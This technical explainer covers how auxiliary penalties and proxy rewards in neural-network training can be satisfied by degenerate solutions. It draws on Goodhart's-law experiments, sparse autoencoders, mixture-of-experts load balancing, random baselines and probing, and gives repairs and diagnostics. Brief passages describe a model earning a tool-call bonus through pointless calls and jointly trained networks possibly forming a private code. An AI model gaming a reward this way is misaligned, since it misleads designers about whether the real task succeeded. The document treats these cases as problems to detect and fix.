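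A designer can also limit optimisation by stopping early. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this would help in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. At each setting, they blended a true reward with another random reward to make proxies at various distances from the true one. They controlled the strength of optimisation in two ways, one of which was an entropy bonus. A large bonus kept the agent's choices varied, and reducing it made the agent pursue the proxy harder.

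The results covered 30,400 data points. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. In this setting, the entropy bonus limits the damage from a bad proxy, but it can also reward meaningless variety.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the decline geometrically. As in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action. The possible frequencies form a shape with flat sides. At first, training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along that side, which may lower the true reward.

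In a small example, an agent takes two actions with frequencies x and y, each between 0 and 1. The true reward is x − 0.2y, but the designer mistook the second action for a useful one and set the proxy to x + 0.5y.

| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training reaches the limit on x | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| Training reaches the limit on y | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

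The best point to stop training is the second row. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. To use it, the designer needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is about 38 degrees here. Any direction within 52 degrees of the proxy's is then safe, because it can't be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's. The last stage of training moves at 63 degrees to the proxy, so the rule stops training before that stage begins.

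The rule is cautious, since it also stops training when a further rise in the proxy would have been a real improvement. The main difficulty in applying it is that it requires knowing the angle between the proxy and the true goal. A designer who has just invented a bonus for touches, tokens or tool calls rarely knows this angle, and estimating it requires some direct measurement of success.

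## Repairing the penalty and testing the trained model

A designer who finds a bad solution that satisfies the penalty can change the network, the penalty or the training schedule. The repairs below are listed roughly from most to least dependable. A constraint built into the architecture comes first because training can't violate it to lower the loss. Loosening the penalty late in training comes last because it leaves every bad solution available.

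### Changing the network or the terms of payment

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models, show what a built-in constraint can do. An autoencoder of this kind explains each of a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers want features that match the concepts the model uses, and they treat sparsity as a proxy for that. The original version minimises

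‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and zⱼ is the strength of feature j. Halving every strength and doubling every dictionary vector halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so designers usually fix the length of the vectors. The TopK version also removes the penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three, which limit sparsity less strictly, recovered almost none, and one found only 3. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit, which leaves training less room to find alternatives. But when some features were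 much rarer than others, as in real language models, TopK recovered only 43 per cent.

A built-in constraint guarantees only the property its designer chose, and it applies even where that property is wrong. TopK allows every input the same number of features, however complicated the input is. If nine in ten photographs show cats, a rule that forces a network to sort them into two groups of equal size will make it put some of the cats in the wrong group.

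Where exact equality is too strict, a one-sided threshold is often better. Jermyn's q-of-N rule for idle gates is an example. For the cat-and-dog network, the designer could replace 1 − H(Y) with

R = max(0, 0.4 − H(Y))

Correct sorting of the uneven collection has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so its penalty falls from 0.53 to zero. A balanced scramble then has no advantage over correct sorting at any penalty weight. The change also weakens the defence against collapse, because a constant label now incurs a penalty of 0.4λ instead of λ. If correct sorting has a main loss of 0.3, λ must exceed 0.75 to prevent collapse, compared with 0.64 before. The designer also has to know roughly how rare the smaller group can be, since the 0.4-bit threshold corresponds to a share of about 8 per cent. The parity rule still incurs no penalty, because its labels are balanced.

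The designer can make a reward bonus conditional on the task succeeding. Suppose a model receives an extra 0.2 for calling a tool, but only if its final answer is correct. A pointless call then adds 0.002 to the expected reward on a question the model answers correctly 1 per cent of the time, but 0.19 on one it answers correctly 95 per cent of the time, so the condition does little to discourage pointless calls on easy questions. Comparing attempts with and without the tool would fix this, but would take roughly twice the compute. A bonus that depends on success also gives no guidance to a model that never succeeds, so potential-based shaping suits that case better.

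### Making the statistic depend on the input

The next repair is to replace the marginal statistic with one that depends on which input produced which output. A good choice is the mutual information between the labels of two photographs of the same animal, taken a moment apart. This is better than the mutual information between a label and its own photograph, which the parity rule also satisfies. The table assumes equal numbers of cats and dogs.

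| Labelling rule | Entropy of the label (bits) | Information about its own photograph (bits) | Information about the second photograph's label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat or dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd or even pixel sum | About 1 | About 1 | About 0 |
| Brighter or darker than the median | 1 | 1 | Nearly 1 in the same light |

The second photograph excludes the parity rule but not the brightness rule. The designer can exclude the brightness rule too by changing the lighting between the two photographs. In general, the two should share what the network should record and differ in everything else. The repair fails when they also share something irrelevant, such as the background in two video frames.

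A conditional penalty can also cause collapse. In the text-prediction task from *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, suppose two words fit a gap equally well and have embeddings of +1 and −1. The best single prediction is their average, 0, which has a squared error of 1. If the encoder gives both words an embedding of 0, the error falls to 0, but the embeddings no longer distinguish the words. The paper therefore recommends objectives that preserve several plausible completions, for example by predicting a distribution instead of a point. The problem is less severe for images because the surrounding patches usually constrain the missing one more tightly.

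### Requiring usable information

Mutual information counts everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for limited observers. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer can use, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is

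H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

where f[x](y) is the probability that rule f gives to the outcome y after seeing x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose an encrypted message reveals whether an enemy will attack, and both possibilities are equally likely. Someone with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so the message has 1 bit of mutual information with the plan. An analyst who can't break it has to give each possibility a probability of 50 per cent with or without the message. The analyst's uncertainty is 1 bit either way, so the usable information is zero. Decrypting the message raises the usable information to 1 bit, even though processing data can never increase mutual information.

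The definition also distinguishes useful representations from scrambled ones because it restricts V. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that if V contained every possible function, a representation would be no more useful than any reversible rewriting of it.

To use the idea in training, the designer can add a small network that tries to recover something from the main network's output, and reward the main network when it succeeds. This excludes any scramble that the small network can't undo. The reward should depend on what the small network can recover from the output. Rewarding outputs that an efficient program can predict from the input would still allow a hash, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

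This repair requires training a second model and justifying the choice of V. If V is too powerful, usable information approaches mutual information and the earlier scrambled solutions satisfy the penalty again, while a V that is too weak makes the penalty exclude features that a later system could use. Two networks trained together may also develop a private code, as may happen in the proposals to reward a reporter for its usefulness to a second model.

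This quantity is easier to estimate than mutual information. For linear observers, Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that halves when the amount of data quadruples. One common estimator of mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256, even when the true value is higher.

A representation can contain usable information about the wrong thing. *Conditional probing* partly addresses this by measuring how much a representation adds to a baseline. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) applies the idea to forecasts that combine a series of numbers with text. It fits one linear model to the numbers and another to the numbers and text together, then subtracts the share of variance explained by the first from the share explained by the second. A designer worried that the usable information is about scenery could use the background as the baseline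 in the same way.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces a related measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It separates this structure from randomness that the observer can't predict, so unpredictable noise should have high entropy but little epiplexity. However, epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure matters for a particular task, so regular but irrelevant scenery would still count.

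### Loosening the penalty late in training

A penalty may be needed early in training to prevent collapse, but it may also distort the finished network. Reducing its weight near the end of training gives the main loss more influence over the final result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does this for one of its extra losses, which trains the language model to predict an additional token ahead. The weight is 0.3 for most of training and drops to 0.1 once the learning rate starts to fall.

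Removing a term completely is riskier, because the network may collapse if the term was preventing that. A network that has learned a contrived solution may also keep it after the penalty is removed, since nothing in the new objective discourages that solution.

### Load balancing and its repairs

The penalty used in mixture-of-experts models illustrates most of these repairs. These language models replace some layers with many sub-networks, called experts. A router gives each expert a probability for each token, then sends the token to the few experts with the highest probabilities. Without the penalty, routers tend to overuse a few experts, which then receive more training and are chosen even more often. This imbalance wastes memory on rarely used experts and slows down the hardware because others are overloaded.

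Designers therefore add a load-balancing loss:

L_balance = N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. If the router sends each token to one expert with probability 1, Pᵢ equals fᵢ. The loss is then N Σ fᵢ², which is lowest when all the shares are equal. For four experts, this minimum is 4 × 4 × (1/4)² = 1.

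The penalty reaches its minimum if the designer uses a fixed hash to assign each token in the vocabulary to one of four experts, so that each expert receives a quarter of the text. The table compares this with a router that learns to send code, mathematics, English and Chinese to separate experts, assuming equal amounts of each.

| Routing rule | Loss over mixed text | Average loss over batches from a single domain |
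|---|---|---|
| One expert for everything | 4 | 4 |
| One expert for each domain | 1 | 4 |
| Fixed hash of the token | 1 | About 1 |

The loss is the same for the specialised router and the hash when it is computed over mixed text. When each batch comes from a single domain, the specialised router gets the worst possible score and the hash gets nearly the best.

A router with nearly uniform probabilities can also get a low loss without balancing the load. If it gives the first expert a probability barely above 0.25 for every token, that expert receives all the tokens, yet the loss is about 4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1. Training is unlikely to stay there because the gradient lowers that expert's probability, but engineers should log the token shares as well as the loss.

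#### When a hash is nearly harmless

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) used fixed hashes on purpose in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*. They trained models with 64 experts in one layer on Reddit discussions, and compared a learned router with several fixed rules. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

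| Routing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts, same computation per token | 24.90 |
| Learned router with a load-balancing loss | 23.65 |
| Hash of the token, balanced by frequency | 23.16 |
| Random hash of the token | 23.22 |
| Similar tokens sent to the same expert | 23.90 |
| Hash of the token's position in the text | 25.07 |

The balanced hash did better than the learned router and needed no penalty. It assigns tokens to experts arbitrarily but consistently. The vocabulary has about 8,000 tokens, and each expert receives the same 125 or so throughout training. A hash of position lacks this consistency, and it did no better than a model without experts. Grouping similar tokens was worse than scattering them, perhaps because similar tokens need the finest distinctions and so benefit from different experts.

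Learned routing did better in some other settings. With five layers of 16 experts, its best perplexity was 23.00, against 23.21 for the hash. It also did better on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens. A hash is therefore acceptable when the designer mainly wants more capacity and an even load, but it can't provide experts that specialise by subject.

#### Balancing over too little text

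Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demons in the Detail* that common training software had made the penalty stricter than designers intended. Large models train on many processors at once, and the software calculated the penalty separately for the few sequences on each one. Those sequences often come from the same domain, such as code, so the router had to spread that domain's tokens evenly over all the experts. Qiu and colleagues instead combined the token counts from many processors before calculating the penalty.

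| Total parameters | Sequences used for balancing | Perplexity | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 13.6% |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 15.3% |
| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 48.1% |
| 15 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 54.3% |
| 43 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 42.1% |
| 43 billion | 128 | 5.779 | 46.3% |

Experts specialised clearly by subject only with the wider balancing. Under the narrow version, no expert had a selection frequency above 0.15 on code or mathematics. Under the wide version, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics, and the model selected many of the same experts for related kinds of Chinese text.

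A larger sample also makes the token shares less noisy, which might have explained the improvement. To check, Qiu and colleagues drew a random sample, no larger than one of the original small batches, from the tokens in the whole batch. This gave a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 from the full batch, so the variety of the text mattered more than the amount.

They also tested whether a designer can correct the problem partway through training. They trained the 3.4-billion-parameter model for 100,000 steps, using more data than the runs in the table above.

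| Switch from 2 sequences to 512 | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Never | 7.383 |
| After 50,000 steps | 7.322 |
| After 30,000 steps | 7.297 |
| After 10,000 steps | 7.283 |
| 512 from the start | 7.199 |

Even the earliest switch recovered only about 54 per cent of the possible improvement, and the latest recovered 33 per cent. Routers tend to settle early, so loosening a penalty later doesn't fully undo its effects.

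The looser penalty spreads the load less evenly across processors. For the 43-billion-parameter model, each step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. Adding back the narrow loss at 1 per cent of the wide loss's weight reduced this to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

#### Balancing without a gradient

A different repair takes the penalty out of the gradient. The designer adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's score sᵢ when choosing experts, and adjusts it after every step:

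choose the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, then set bᵢ ← bᵢ + η sign(n̄ − nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, n̄ is the average over all experts, and η is a small step size. An overloaded expert becomes slightly less likely to be chosen next time. Only the main loss trains the scores, so balancing no longer pulls them away from what helps prediction.

The bias still depends only on token counts, so this method does no more than the loss to rule out a hash. It also needs varied batches. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, perplexity was 8.521 when the counts came from 4 sequences and 8.080 when they came from 512, but the ordinary loss did slightly better at 512.

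Developers often combine methods. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) lists Qwen3 as a model that balances over the global batch, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL as models that use biases. But DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very weak loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a sequence, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers found biases insufficient alone and got better results by pairing them with a down-weighted loss.

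*DeepSeek-V4* keeps this combination, with a bias step of 0.001 and a loss weight of only 0.0001. In the first three expert layers, it replaces the learned router with a fixed hash of the token. This hash is the supposedly degenerate solution, which the designers judged good enough for those layers.

### Noise inputs and random networks

After repairing a penalty, the designer still has to find out what the trained network learned. One quick test is to replace the inputs with noise. If a score is supposed to reflect meaningful content, it should then fall to chance. In 2018 Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni studied pairs of networks that had learned to communicate about pictures. One network sent a symbol, and the other used it to pick the right picture out of two. The pairs still succeeded when the pictures were noise, so their success didn't show that the symbols referred to objects.

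Passing this test is not enough, as research on sparse autoencoders shows. Researchers often judge these autoencoders by automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature from text that activates it, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to the Pythia language models. When they replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise, the score fell almost to chance. But when they kept the text and randomised the model's weights, the largest model scored similarly to its trained version.

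The score therefore depended on structure in the text, but not necessarily on anything the model had learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse patterns already present in language. They also found that the range of tokens a feature responded to did separate the models. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, while features in randomised models still responded to only one or a few tokens.

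A random network is also a fairer baseline than chance. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports that probes reached 94 per cent accuracy on a trained model's activations and 84 per cent on a random model's. Training therefore added 10 points, much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. One of the benchmark's other measures was higher for autoencoders trained on the random model.

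Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed its dictionary vectors at random values, fixed the encoder that decides when each feature is active, or let the dictionary vectors move only a limited distance from a random start. Their main comparisons were close:

| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
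| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For variance explained and editing, only the baseline with movable vectors came this close. That baseline wasn't entirely random, because each vector could turn by up to 37 degrees, which allows a learned component of 0.6 alongside a random one of 0.8. With fixed dictionary vectors, the variance explained fell to 0.58. The results are strong evidence against relying on these scores, but weaker evidence that the trained features are meaningless.

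Random baselines can also do worse than trained models. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study a model of patients' disease histories. Random features beat the autoencoder on some measures of selectivity, but they left 67 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 0.2 per cent for the autoencoder. They also scored only 0.22, against 0.70, on recovering rules that describe the features. The comparison is most informative when both versions use the same number of active features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), the versions with random dictionary vectors reconstructed the activations less well than the trained ones, even though they used more features.

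### Probes with meaningless labels

A powerful probe can learn a property on its own, so its accuracy may reveal little about the representation. Training the same probe on meaningless labels shows how much it can learn without help from the representation.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave every word a fixed random label and trained probes to predict either these labels or the words' real parts of speech from a language model's representations. A linear probe was about 97 per cent accurate on parts of speech and about 71 per cent accurate on the random labels. A slightly larger probe also reached about 97 per cent on parts of speech, but about 93 per cent on the random labels. The linear probe's result on parts of speech is better evidence about the representation because the gap between its two scores is much wider.

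Shuffling labels separately for every example tests for a different fault. No rule then connects the inputs to the labels, so accuracy on new examples should be at chance. If it is higher, examples have probably leaked from the training set into the test set. Accuracy on the training set may still be perfect, because a linear probe with more input dimensions than training examples can usually fit any labels.

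A designer can also probe for real properties that the network should not contain. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders that each had room for only 4,096. A good measure's scores should correlate with the autoencoders' true quality on the features they could have learned, but not on the others. For probes that used a single autoencoder feature, the correlation was 0.70 on the learnable features and 0.01 on the others. For a measure called targeted probe perturbation, at its largest setting, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.71, so its scores depended on something other than what its designers intended.

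### Measuring something training did not optimise

The most direct test is to measure the desired property with a metric that was not in the training objective. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with rare and common features, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so they looked equally good when judged by reconstruction alone. But three of them had recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones.

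The new measure also needs testing. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the known features and scored it with spurious correlation removal, which measures how well deleting certain features removes a bias from a classifier. The perfect autoencoder ranked below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. On real language-model activations, scores on this measure and on targeted probe perturbation both fell during training at their largest setting, as if training had made the autoencoders worse.

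Some measures fail because they reach their maximum too early. Probes using 16 features were over 99 per cent accurate on individual included features for almost every trained autoencoder, even though the match between the learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Scores also vary randomly. When Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times, the smallest difference that could reliably separate two single scores was 0.008 for one probing measure but 0.086 for spurious correlation removal at its largest setting.

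A designer can apply the same checks to a small custom test. It should give a high score to a solution built by hand or trained with labels, a low score to a deliberately broken one, and nearly the same score when repeated. For the cat-and-dog network, the test should not include any labelled photographs that the designer used to choose the penalty weight.

### Sweeping the penalty weight

Training the network at several penalty weights, including zero, shows whether the desired property changes with the penalty. Roller and colleagues did this for the learned router with 64 experts.

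| Weight of the load-balancing loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24.80 |
| 0.01 | 23.95 |
| 0.05 | 23.68 |
| 0.1 | 23.65 |
| 0.5 | 23.68 |

Without the loss, adding experts improved perplexity by only 0.1. A loss weight of 0.05 gained most of the available benefit, and increasing it tenfold made no difference. This is good evidence that balance helped, but not that the router had learned meaningful assignments, because the fixed hash reached a perplexity of 23.16.

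In Qiu and colleagues' sweep, by contrast, changing the weight made little difference. With the loss calculated over 4 sequences, weights of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.008 gave perplexities of 8.159, 8.154 and 8.167. Calculating it over 512 sequences, with a weight of 0.008, gave 8.038. That improvement over the best 4-sequence result is about nine times the range of the sweep, so the designer needed to change the statistic rather than its weight.

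A useful sweep of the penalty weight covers a wide range, with each value several times the last, and uses more than one random seed. The designer should plot the penalty, the main loss and the independent measure together. If the penalty improves but the intended property stays flat or gets worse, the network is probably satisfying the penalty in some other way. Continuing training from the correct solution can then show whether the objective favours the alternative.

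### From symptom to next step

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty stays near its worst value and the outputs hardly vary | Collapse, because the weight is too low or the gradient doesn't reach the right layer | Compare the total loss of a constant output with that of the intended solution, then raise the weight or penalise an earlier layer |
| The penalty is already near its best value before training | Random weights satisfy it | Choose a statistic on which untrained networks score badly |
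| The penalty is excellent but the wanted property is at chance | A hash-like solution or an irrelevant feature | Compare outputs for two views of the same thing, and vary the background and lighting |
| The score survives pure noise | The network relies on low-level detail | Use training pairs that share content but differ in detail |
| A random network scores about as well | The score reflects the data or the architecture | Find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones |
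| A probe does well on meaningless labels | The probe is too powerful, or test examples have leaked into training | Use a simpler probe, check the data split and report the gap between real and meaningless labels |
| The wanted property gets worse as the weight rises | The penalty counts against the intended solution, or overwhelms the main loss | Use a one-sided threshold or more varied batches, and lower the weight |
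| The wanted property doesn't change with the weight | The statistic is a poor proxy, or another part of training already supplies the property | Change the statistic, or remove the term if the network does as well without it |
| The bonus rises but the success rate doesn't | The model has found a cheap way to earn the bonus | Pay only on success, or use potential-based shaping if success is rare |
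| Results differ widely between seeds | The outcome depends on the starting weights | Run more seeds and continue training from both the intended and the contrived solutions |
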